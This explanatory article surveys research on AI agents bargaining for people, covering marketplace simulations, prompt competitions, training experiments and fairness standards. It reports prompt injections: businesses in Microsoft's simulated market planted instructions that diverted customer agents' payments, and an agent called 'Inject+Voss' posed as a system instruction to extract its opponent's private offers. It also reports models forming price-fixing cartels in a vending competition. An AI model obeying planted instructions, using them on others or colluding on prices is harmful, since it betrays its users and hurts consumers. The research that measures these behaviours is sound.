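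Instructions had some effect. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), relays a Financial Times report that agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books lower on their owners' lists so that everyone would get one. That would count as bad bargaining under a score based only on each owner's ranking, even if the owner would have approved.

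### The first offer usually wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) examines more closely how models search and compare. In this simulated market at Microsoft, some agents bought for customers and others sold for Mexican restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for businesses, questioned them by message, received offers and paid for one.

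The study measured consumer welfare, the sum of all customers' gains. The researchers valued a suitable meal at twice the average price of the dishes a customer wanted. If those dishes cost $20 on average, a customer who paid $18 for a suitable meal gained $22. A customer who wanted live music but paid $18 at a restaurant without it lost $18, because the researchers gave no value to a meal that met only some of a customer's requirements.

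Under realistic search, the commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google beat a simple rule that chose the cheapest business with the right menu items. The agents could ask about features such as parking, which the rule ignored. When the software gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Talking to several businesses can therefore help a customer a lot if the agent starts with good candidates.

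When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses. Gemini-2.5-Flash messaged all of them, but contacting more businesses did not generally lead to better purchases.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that the models' habit of accepting early offers contributed to this decline. When three businesses made offers, the customer's agent chose the first one 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. The third offer rarely won. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate when hiring contractors, choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but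 in this case it was only 4.5 times.

If customers' agents don't wait, a business gains more from replying quickly than from lowering its price, and a rival's cheaper offer no longer limits what the first seller can charge. It is less clear how much customers lose, because the businesses in the test of first offers may have been identical, as the three businesses were in a related test of whether the order of search results mattered. If so, waiting would not have brought a better deal, though the agents had no way to know that in advance.

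Each of these markets ran on a single model, so the study compares markets and includes no bargaining between models from different developers. Some businesses used fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or instructions meant to take control of the customer's agent. OpenAI's models varied widely in how well they resisted these tricks. GPT-4.1 mostly resisted them, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but GPT-4o and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b were far more vulnerable, and the planted instructions often diverted all of their payments. Newer models have replaced most of those in the study and may wait longer before accepting an offer.

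### Rival vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, puts models from different developers in the same market. Each model runs a vending machine at the same location, so they compete for customers instead of buying from one another. The test therefore doesn't show how a buyer and a seller from different developers divide a surplus.

In a mid-2026 round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Balances depend on stocking and pricing as well as negotiation, so they don't measure bargaining skill alone.

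Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch article, recounts that the models negotiated prices with one another. They were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, which reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64. If each machine sold 100 bottles at the agreed price, each would earn $65. If all those customers went to the cheapest machine instead, Sol would earn $192 and the others nothing.

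This situation is more like the games Affonso used to test cooperation than like haggling over a bicycle. It also carries a danger that two-party matches can't show, because a market with many agents protects buyers only as long as the sellers don't coordinate. If the sellers keep to a minimum price, customers who walk to another machine find the same price there, so their outside option is worthless. Sol restored competition by breaking the agreement. Futurism reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, also formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena.

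### Responses to unequal agents

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for models that trade on people's behalf did not yet exist. By October, the company was asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while reaching a fair result, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Ifeng. Anthropic declined to comment, but one person familiar with the work said the company was studying "negotiation norms" for dealings between models, including how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side.

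Agents do need to be somewhat suspicious of each other. The same report describes research by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. In one negotiation, an agent planted instructions in its messages to make its opponent reveal private information.

Norms of fairness could also hurt the people who rely on them. If one developer's models bargain with restraint and another's don't, the first developer's users get worse deals. The cooperative agents in Project Swap accepted this kind of loss for their owners, though they were trading only books.

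Anthropic has also considered having users sign a document that confirms an agent's task and the rules it must follow. Bansal and colleagues note that Google's protocol for agent payments already uses digitally signed "mandates". A signed mandate could settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its budget, but it would not have helped the owner of the folding bicycle if $38 was within the agreed limits.

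Changing the rules of the market might do more, because under good rules outcomes depend less on haggling skill. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality, and they consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) argues that the existing protocols for trade between agents lack an allocation layer to decide who gets what. Auctions also have shortcomings. Aldridge points out that the impossibility results in the theory of trade still apply under new technology, and in Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, agents that knew each other's limits demanded so much that they missed good trades.

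Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly but that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms. He asks whether someone harmed by the combined actions of many agents could reach anyone with the authority to correct the result. A user with a weak agent would first have to notice the harm. Anthropic could detect it only because it ran the same market several times with different models, which an ordinary user can't do.

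## Can instructions or training change who wins?

Instructions can change who wins when both agents run on the same model. In a competition at MIT, the best agent gained five times as much per negotiation as the worst, although most prompts made far less difference. Training nearly doubled some small models' share of the surplus, but one of them then made only about half as many deals. None of these experiments tested whether good instructions let a weak model beat a strong one from another developer.

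### One model and hundreds of prompts

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in the journal PNAS in 2026) reports on a competition with 180,098 negotiations between agents that 278 people designed by writing prompts. Every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the competition isolates the effect of instructions but can't show differences between developers.

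Participants practiced on the sale of a used lamp. In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. After seeing their results, 197 people entered agents in the final round, where every agent negotiated with every other in both roles. The three scenarios were the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. The organizers judged how much value an agent claimed, how much the two sides created together, what impression it left on the other side and how few messages it needed.

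The researchers also tried to increase the prompts' effect on the agents' behavior. They reduced the randomness in the model's replies and began every agent's instructions with an order to pretend it had "never learned anything about negotiation" and to base all its behavior on the participant's advice. In pilot tests, agents followed the prompts much more closely with this opening.

| Scenario | Average deal rate | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
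|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 68% | 40% | 86% |
| Employment contract | 69% | 44% | 84% |
| Rental contract | 63% | 39% | 87% |

In the chair sale, the weakest agent gained an average of $9.80 per negotiation and the strongest $49.13, counting failed negotiations as zero. The published averages imply a surplus of about $80, so these two agents captured roughly 12% and 61% of it. In the five-model tournament, where every model had the same prompt, the equivalent scores, averaged over both roles, ranged from 38% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 60% for o3.

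The best and worst scores exaggerate how much a typical prompt matters, because 197 entries will include a few very good and very bad ones. The standard deviation of the agents' scores was about 6 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the five models in the tournament. So switching between ordinary prompts changed scores less than switching between models, although the games differed and five models are a small sample.

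### Warm agents and dominant agents

GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness and advocacy of one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts and mostly agreed with the model. The table shows the average difference in an agent's results for every 10 extra points of each trait. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

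| Result | 10 points warmer | 10 points more dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Chair, all negotiations | +$0.60 | +$0.60 |
| Chair, completed deals only | −$0.20* | +$0.80 |
| Employment, all negotiations | +22 points | +5 points* |
| Employment, completed deals only | −7 points | +6 points |
| Rental, all negotiations | +45 points | −3 points* |
| Rental, completed deals only | −18 points | +2 points* |

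Warm agents got slightly worse terms in the contracts they completed, but they completed more of them. A failed contract negotiation gave each side 500 points, while a completed one averaged more than 2,100 points in the job negotiation and 2,700 in the rental negotiation, so avoiding failure was worth more than getting slightly better terms.

Vaccaro and colleagues also conclude that dominance made agents more likely to end without a deal, but their support for this is indirect. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations failed more often. In the main estimates, the effect of dominance on the deal rate could be zero in all four scenarios, including the table.

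Warmth and dominance both had small effects. An agent rated 50 points more dominant gained about $3 more from an $80 surplus. Together, they account for only about a tenth of the differences between agents' average gains in the chair sale. Participants chose how warm to make their agents, so warm prompts may also have been better in other ways.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two agents whose prompts led to different results. "The Art of the Deal" had a prompt that called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

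The 157 participants who entered both rounds instead made their agents less warm and more dominant, on average, after the first set of results. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating anyway.

### Tactics that exploit the other model

One of the best agents at claiming value, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a message for the other model to follow. It sent what looked like a system instruction asking its opponent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, with a promise that the sender would not see the answers. When the opponent later proposed anything worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked, "How am I supposed to do that?", a question taken from the negotiation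 writer Chris Voss.

Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% in opponents' ratings of the experience, which hurt its overall standing. The tactic may also work less well on other models, since GPT-4.1 mostly resisted planted instructions in Microsoft's simulated market.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its instructions told it to work through its goals, the value of each term, its walkaway point and the other side's likely priorities, and to keep all of this hidden. It earned the most points in the contract negotiations and left the second-best impression of any agent. Current models often reason this way without being asked, so the same prompt would probably give them a smaller advantage. When Liang and Xu allowed GPT-5.2 to reason more, the split barely changed.

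These are results for individual agents. Vaccaro and colleagues did not test either tactic systematically, for example by adding it to prompts that lacked it.

### How much depends on the person writing the prompt?

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked how much people's own prompts affect a sale when everyone has the same goal. Each participant wrote a strategy for an agent that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. Participants could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting, and their bonus depended on the surplus their agents won in both roles.

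The results varied far more than chance differences in a model's replies would explain if the agents were interchangeable. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no access to them. An embedding of the prompt, which represents its text as a long list of numbers, explained 63%. The 63% figure may be somewhat high, because such a long list can fit some of the variation by chance.

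A separate group of people negotiated with each other over the same car. According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the agents' results varied at least as much as these people's did. Gender and personality predicted results in both groups, but sometimes in opposite directions, so a good human negotiator did not necessarily write a good prompt. The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". Imas says in his slides that using better models made "not much of a difference".

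### Training a small model to hold out

A company can also change the model itself. Bergemann and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which have 8 and 14 billion parameters. The training had two stages:

1. **Imitation.** DeepSeek-R1 bargained with copies of itself, and the Qwen models learned to reproduce its moves.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The Qwen models bargained with GPT-4.1. The software ran eight attempts at each negotiation and made the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

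The researchers then tested each version as buyer and seller against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, in 19,200 negotiations altogether. The table shows some of the largest changes. The last two rows cover listings where any deal would hurt at least one side.

| Model and measure | Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's surplus share | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
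| 8B buyer's surplus share | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller's deal rate | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller's deal rate | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B seller's accepted losses | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| 8B seller's accepted losses | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation training raised the surplus share by 15 to 40 percentage points in every combination of model, role and opponent. The trained 8B buyer got 40.8% of the surplus when GPT-4.1 was the seller, matching DeepSeek-V3's share against the same seller on the same listings in the tournament. However, DeepSeek-V3 reached a deal in 98.8% of those negotiations, while the trained 8B buyer did so in only about 70%.

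The skill also carried over to unfamiliar conditions. In the cheapest fifth of listings, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%, even though the examples it imitated came only from DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. Training can therefore transfer a way of bargaining from one developer's model to another's.

Whether imitation helped overall depended on how well the model bargained before training. The untrained 8B buyer was so weak that imitation raised both its deal rate and its share of the surplus. The 14B seller already closed nearly every deal, and imitation made it too selective. Counting failed negotiations as zero, it captured about 38% of the available surplus from GPT-4.1 before training and at most about 34% afterwards, because it won a larger share of each deal but closed half as many.

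### Why reinforcement learning undid the gains

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, the number that the second stage tries to increase:

reward = 0.5 × valid commands + 0.5 × commands that run + 0.5 × consistent offers + surplus share

Each part of the reward runs from 0 to 1, and the last part is 0 if there is no deal or if the model accepts a loss. Suppose the bicycle seller, whose limit is $60, meets a buyer who can pay only $50. Selling loses $10 and walking away loses nothing, but both earn the same reward. This explains why the 8B seller went back to accepting losses, and the obvious remedy would be to penalize deals made at a loss.

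The reward explains less about the fall in surplus share. Bergemann and colleagues argue that it favored closing deals because a deal can earn something and walking away never does. But when a good deal is possible, walking away is in fact worth nothing, and the last part of the reward averages out to the surplus share times the deal rate, the same measure they used to rank the tournament. Yet reinforcement with this reward lowered that measure. The 8B buyer captured about 28% of the surplus from GPT-4.1 after imitation, but could have captured at most 20.4% after reinforcement, even if it had closed every deal.

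The other three parts may be responsible, because they make up 1.5 of the 2.5 points available and a model that settles quickly has fewer chances to issue a faulty command or make an inconsistent offer. The researchers call the work a pilot study, with one training opponent and one learning method, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally makes models softer bargainers. The 30-billion-parameter model that outbargained GPT-5.4 was also trained with reinforcement learning.

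### Giving the buyer a score to aim for

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* tries a cheaper approach. Its prompt gives a buyer the score by which the test will judge it. The buyer then estimates the seller's hidden cost from the seller's concessions and calculates what each price would be worth. The score is a weighted sum of three numbers:

score = 1.01 × buyer's surplus share + 0.88 × fraction of the seller's markup removed + 1.10 × match with the desired product

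The weights come from a survey in which 180 people chose the better of two negotiations. BargainArena's camera has a cost of $400, a buyer's limit of $500 and an opening price of $550. A deal at $450 scores about 2.2, and a deal at $500 still scores 1.4 even though it gains the buyer nothing. The published averages imply that a failed negotiation scores zero, so the score strongly favors closing a deal.

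| Buyer, one product | Score before | Score with feedback | Deal rate before | Deal rate with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.25 | 1.51 | 86.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.14 | 1.45 | 73.0% | 97.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.33 | 1.41 | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Average of six newer models | 1.58 | 1.75 | 96.4% | 96.6% |

GPT-4o-mini improved only because it closed more deals. Its score per completed deal fell slightly, from 1.57 to 1.49. The six newer models, which include gpt-oss-20b, already closed nearly every deal, so their improvement came from better prices. On the camera, that improvement would be worth about $10, or a tenth of the surplus.

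The method didn't make the models equal. With one product, GPT-5.1's lead over gpt-oss-20b grew from 0.52 to 0.61, because the stronger model gained more from the same prompt. With several products, the lead shrank from 0.96 to 0.69.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) gpt-oss-20b on negotiations that people had preferred had a similarly mixed effect. The model's score barely changed with one product, from 1.325 to 1.332, but rose from 0.99 to 1.46 with several products, mostly because it reached a deal 93.1% of the time, up from 65.3%. The results for both methods cover only buyers.

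Another set of instructions had opposite effects on different models. It made the buyer raise its offers on a fixed schedule, from half of its budget to all of it. With one product, gpt-oss-120b's deal rate fell from 89.6% to 4.9%. Gemini-3-Flash closed only 76.7% of its deals on the same schedule, but it got such good prices that its score rose from 1.87 to 2.12. That was higher than its score with the feedback method.

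### Why some studies find that prompts hardly matter

Anthropic's experiments seem to contradict these results, but differences in the kind of instruction explain much of the conflict. In Project Deal, asking for an aggressive agent had no clear effect on prices, and in the Project Swap reruns, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

Asking an agent to be tough changes its tone, and tone had little effect at MIT either. The prompts that made a large difference gave the agent a procedure, such as NegoMate's preparation or a schedule of offers, or information to calculate with, such as the discount factors in Liang and Xu's study. Anthropic also relied on short interviews, while participants in the other two experiments wrote full strategies and tested them repeatedly.

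The studies also measure influence differently. In the MIT chair sale, an agent's own prompt explains only about 2% of the variation between single negotiations, because the opponent and chance matter too. Those other influences mostly average out over an agent's 392 negotiations, so the prompt explains most of the differences between agents' averages. Imas and colleagues' 63% can't be compared with a figure from another study unless both describe the same kind of average.

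The disagreement about models is harder to resolve. Imas and colleagues found little benefit from better models, while Anthropic found a clear advantage for Opus over Haiku. The Camry negotiation always had a $4,000 surplus and a natural midpoint of $20,000, and many deals split the surplus evenly, which left a stronger model less room to do better. Anthropic's agents also had to find partners and judge unfamiliar goods. In the five-model tournament, expert advice in the shared prompt did not remove the differences between models. Measuring how much a prompt can reduce those differences would require a tournament that tries many prompts on each of several developers' models.

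## Do similar outcomes show that the models reason alike?

Similar outcomes do not show that the models reason alike. Two models can divide a surplus in the same way after making different offers, and they can make the same offers for different reasons. Arguing from similar outcomes to similar reasoning requires separate evidence for each of four claims: the models reach similar splits, they make similar offers along the way, their offers change similarly when conditions change, and the same kind of reasoning produces those changes. The last claim is the hardest to test.

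### One split, several possible rules

Two models can reach similar splits through different offers. In the five-model tournament, o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro took similar shares as sellers, but o3 opened much higher and conceded faster.

An early comparison with economic theory shows that how models split a surplus reveals little about how they reason. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle over one item. When both sides know the buyer's highest acceptable price and the seller's lowest, Rubinstein's theory predicts that the seller's share of the surplus depends only on the discount factors, not on the size of the surplus. The researchers held the buyer's limit fixed and varied the seller's. The seller's share stayed roughly constant, which they took as a match with the theory.

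A much simpler rule would pass the same test. A seller that always holds out for 60% of the surplus, without considering what delay costs, also gets a constant share. The prompts set no discount factors. Deng and colleagues estimated them afterwards from the prices, and some factor fits almost any result. For example, if both sides are equally patient, a first proposer's share of 60% implies a factor of 0.67.

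They also made some agents impatient by describing them as busy and eager to close, "even if that means settling for a slightly lower price". Prices shifted as expected, but an agent could produce that shift just by following the instruction. The researchers called the work a proof of concept because it tested only one model.

### Changing the stakes and the opponent

Changing the conditions is a better test of whether two models follow the same rule. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) did this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In theory, a self-interested responder accepts any positive amount, so the proposer should offer almost nothing, but people typically offer 40% to 50% of the sum.

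The researchers asked six models for an offer at stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The proposer was either the model itself or a person it was advising, and the responder was either another AI or a person. They repeated each combination at least 50 times. The models gave their answers separately, so none bargained with another.

| Model | Average offer | Change when the stake is ten times larger | Change when the responder is a person |
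|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | −4.8 points | +27.2 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 | −23.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +0.1* | +6.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −15.6 | +12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −6.0 | −1.8* |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 | +6.6 |

An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance. Four models offered less as the stakes rose, Google's Gemma offered more, and GPT-5 mini barely changed. Four were more generous to people than to AIs, while Gemma was much less generous to people. If all six models followed the same rule, their offers would not move in opposite directions.

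Models can also behave alike in one role but not in the other. As responders, Gemma and the larger Llama model had similar minimum acceptable offers, averaging about 12% and 10% respectively, but as proposers they offered 23% and 44%.

DeepSeek and Gemma make the clearest comparison. These are the offers implied by Araujo and Uhlig's regression, which estimates how offers vary with the stake and the players:

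| Proposer and responder | DeepSeek at $10 | DeepSeek at $10,000 | Gemma at $10 | Gemma at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and AI | 54% | 6% | 50% | 5% |
| AI and person | 50% | 50% | 11% | 29% |
| Person advised by AI, and AI | 10% | 10% | about 0% | 86% |
| Person advised by AI, and person | 49% | 46% | about 0% | 7% |

Three of the four cases show that the two models followed different rules. In the fourth, where an AI proposed to an AI, they behaved almost identically, even in how they responded to higher stakes, so testing only that case would have suggested that they followed the same rule.

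Both models make predictable offers, though neither offers a fixed percentage. The stake and the types of player account for 94% of the variation in DeepSeek's offers and 89% in Gemma's, but the two models respond to these factors differently.

Some of the difference between acting and advising may come from the wording, because only the advice prompts described the task as "an economic problem". The comparison between human and AI responders doesn't have this flaw. Most of the models were small enough to run on a laptop, so larger ones may behave differently.

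In Affonso's games, a difference between two models also appeared only when conditions changed. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where players choose to cooperate or betray, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both cooperated most of the time through the ninth round. In the last round, when nobody could retaliate any more, Opus still cooperated 57% of the time and Gemini never did.

### The pull towards an even split

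The best evidence that the models are alike comes from Liang and Xu's work on supply contracts. They report that all nine models reached splits closer to even than theory predicts. On average, the more patient side also did better, as theory predicts.

Players with no strategy in common would show much the same tendency toward an even split. Where theory gives the buyer 13% of the surplus, a mistake can lower the buyer's share by at most 13 points but can raise it by up to 87. Pairs that chose a split at random would average 50%. The models' common response to patience may show only that they could use the formula for applying the discount factors, since the prompt stated both the formula and the factors.

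The claim also doesn't fit Qwen3-Max, whose buyers averaged 91.4% in self-play across the four patience settings. No seller lost money in the flagships' self-play, so no buyer took more than 100%. Qwen3-Max's buyers must therefore have taken at least 66% in the setting where theory predicts 13%, well past an even split. And if they took less than the predicted 91% when they were the more patient side, they must have averaged more in the other three settings, which would be the wrong response to patience.

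Liang and Xu also infer from the sellers' opening offers that the models share a shortcut. In theory, a seller that moves first should make an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept. The sellers instead proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the best orders for a low-demand buyer (40) and a high-demand buyer (80). But the average would also be 60 if half the sellers proposed 40 units and half proposed 80, so it can't show that the models shared a shortcut.

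Swapping the buyer and seller roles tests more directly whether two models bargain alike. If they bargained identically, it would not matter which one was the buyer. Among the three flagships, swapping roles changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 points.

### Does the written reasoning produce the offer?

If two models responded alike in every condition, their written reasoning might show whether they got there in the same way, but only if the writing helps to produce the offer. Araujo and Uhlig required models to write a rationale before naming an amount. Many kept citing fairness even as their offers moved away from equal splits. Some misapplied theory, for example by recommending tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, in a one-round game. The researchers warn that a stated rationale is not reliable evidence of how a model arrived at its offer.

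Other evidence suggests that the models' written reasoning is related to how well they play. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a test of strategic reasoning in games scored in chips, used other models to grade the players' reasoning. Each extra point in the grade for reasoning about private information was associated with a gain that was 1.15 chips larger in the games where private information mattered most than in other games. This is a correlation, and a stronger model might both write better reasoning and play better without one causing the other. A direct test would be to alter the reasoning and check whether the offer changes.

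Models can also reason about the same questions and still play differently. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models often reasoned about how long the game would last and what their opponent would do next, but they had distinct playing styles, which affected how well they did.

Affonso compared the vocabulary of 41,520 reasoning samples to see whether models from the same developer wrote alike. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation, grouping the models by developer scored 0.001 overall. Anthropic's models formed a group, with an average of 0.48, but each OpenAI model he scored was closer to another developer's models than to OpenAI's other models. Shared vocabulary is only a rough sign of shared reasoning, so this is weak evidence both for developer styles and for a style common to all models.

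### Other sources of likeness

A shared prompt can make both the offers and the reasoning look alike. Bergemann and colleagues' prompt recommended a strategy and required four steps before each decision: identify the limit, recall it, calculate the gain and decide. Any two models that obeyed would write similar private notes. Deng and colleagues told their agents to be "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational", which makes a match with a theory of rational players less surprising.

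Shared training text is another possible cause of similar outcomes. Across Affonso's 25 models, scores for coordinating with another player ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, while cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. He suggests that the models learned similar logic and mathematics from similar text, and that later training by each developer made them differ in how often they cooperate. He did not vary the training, so this remains a hypothesis.

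The ultimatum game appears in many textbooks and papers, so a model might copy the offers people usually make. Araujo and Uhlig think such copying played little or no role, but they base this on rationales that they warn readers not to trust.

Models can also learn directly from one another. The DeepSeek model in the ultimatum study is a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, so it is partly the work of both developers. Bergemann and colleagues also transferred a bargaining style between the same two model families in a training experiment.

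With only three developers in the sample, coincidences are likely. If each developer's models were equally likely to favor buyers or sellers, all three would lean the same way a quarter of the time. The models also change quickly. Liang and Xu expect the broad patterns they found to last, because the patterns recurred across about three generations of models, but they treat the exact shares and rankings as temporary. They acknowledge that they have not tested models outside that range.

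### Identical bargainers can fail to agree

Two models that reason alike might still fail to reach a deal. Suppose the buyer and seller in the bicycle sale each insist on 70% of the $40 surplus. The seller won't go below $88 and the buyer won't go above $72, so they never trade, even though they follow the same rule.

Deadlock requires a refusal to concede, not just an aggressive opening offer. Copies of o3 opened aggressively but closed 99.3% of their worthwhile deals because they then made concessions. The closest case to deadlock is the Qwen3-14B seller that lost about half of its deals after imitation training. However, its opponents were other models, so this case does not show two equally tough agents blocking each other.

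### Two fair answers to the same problem

Two agents that both want a fair result can also fail to agree, because there is more than one standard of fairness. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two players divide a pie. The first player gets a fraction *x* and gains *x*. The second gets the rest and gains √(1 − *x*), so each additional slice adds less to its gain. If they don't agree, both gain nothing.

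Nash's solution is *x* = 2/3, where the product of the gains, *x*√(1 − *x*), is largest. The equal-gain solution, which *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) defines as giving everyone the same improvement over no deal, requires *x* = √(1 − *x*). That gives *x* ≈ 0.618. For a pie worth $100, the main standards give:

| Standard | First player's money | Second player's money | First player's gain | Second player's gain |
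|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | $50.00 | $50.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Equal gains | $61.80 | $38.20 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Largest product (Nash) | $66.67 | $33.33 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Largest total gain | $75.00 | $25.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If the first player insists on Nash's division and the second on equal gains, their claims total $104.87. Neither is greedy by its own standard, but they can't reach a deal unless one of them accepts less.

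More careful reasoning won't necessarily settle the dispute, because each standard can be defended. Nash's answer doesn't depend on the units used to measure each player's gain. The equal-gain answer does, because doubling every number on the second player's scale would raise the first player's money from $61.80 to about $82.84. Equal gains therefore make sense only if the players' gains are comparable. But Nash's method gives the second player less money precisely because small amounts matter so much to it, which many people would consider unfair.

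A third standard, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could have gained. In this example, it gives the same result as equal gains. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites some experimental evidence that people prefer results closer to this standard than to Nash's.

These differences disappear when the gains are in money and the parties bargain over a single price. In the bicycle sale, every dollar one side loses goes to the other, so the Nash, equal-gain and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions all give $80. Two models with different standards of fairness could therefore look identical in a price tournament and disagree only on a problem like the pie.

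### Agents that learned different standards

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) showed this kind of clash in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, using small trained agents rather than language models. In one game, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert and gain nothing unless they choose the same one.

| Outcome | First player's gain | Second player's gain | Standard that favors it |
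|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | Largest total |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | Most for the worse-off player |
| Both follow the same coin toss | 3 on average | 1.5 on average | Largest product (Nash) |
| They choose differently | 0 | 0 | None |

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in pairs, then tested each agent with its training partner (self-play) and with agents from separate training runs (cross-play). In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the prisoner's dilemma, agents usually cooperated in cross-play too. In games like the concert choice, they did well in self-play, slightly worse in cross-play with agents trained to the same standard, and much worse with agents trained to a different one. The agents had access to each other's payoffs, so hidden information was not the cause.

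In one of the training methods, each agent learned while anticipating how the other would learn, with no standard of fairness given to either. Separate runs of this method settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs failed to coordinate. Agents that learn in the same way can therefore still acquire incompatible habits.

Another method trained agents to punish a partner that stopped cooperating. In a more complex coin-collecting game, these agents sometimes punished a partner that was following a different but equally impartial standard, because they misclassified its behavior as cheating.

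Stastny and colleagues reduced these failures by giving agents several acceptable standards. An agent that detected the other following a different standard picked again from its own set. Coordination then failed only when the two agents had no standard in common. But if an agent accepts two standards and its opponent accepts only one of them, the agent will end up following the opponent's standard. In the $100 example, a first player willing to accept either Nash's division or equal gains would lose $4.87 to an opponent that insisted on equal gains.
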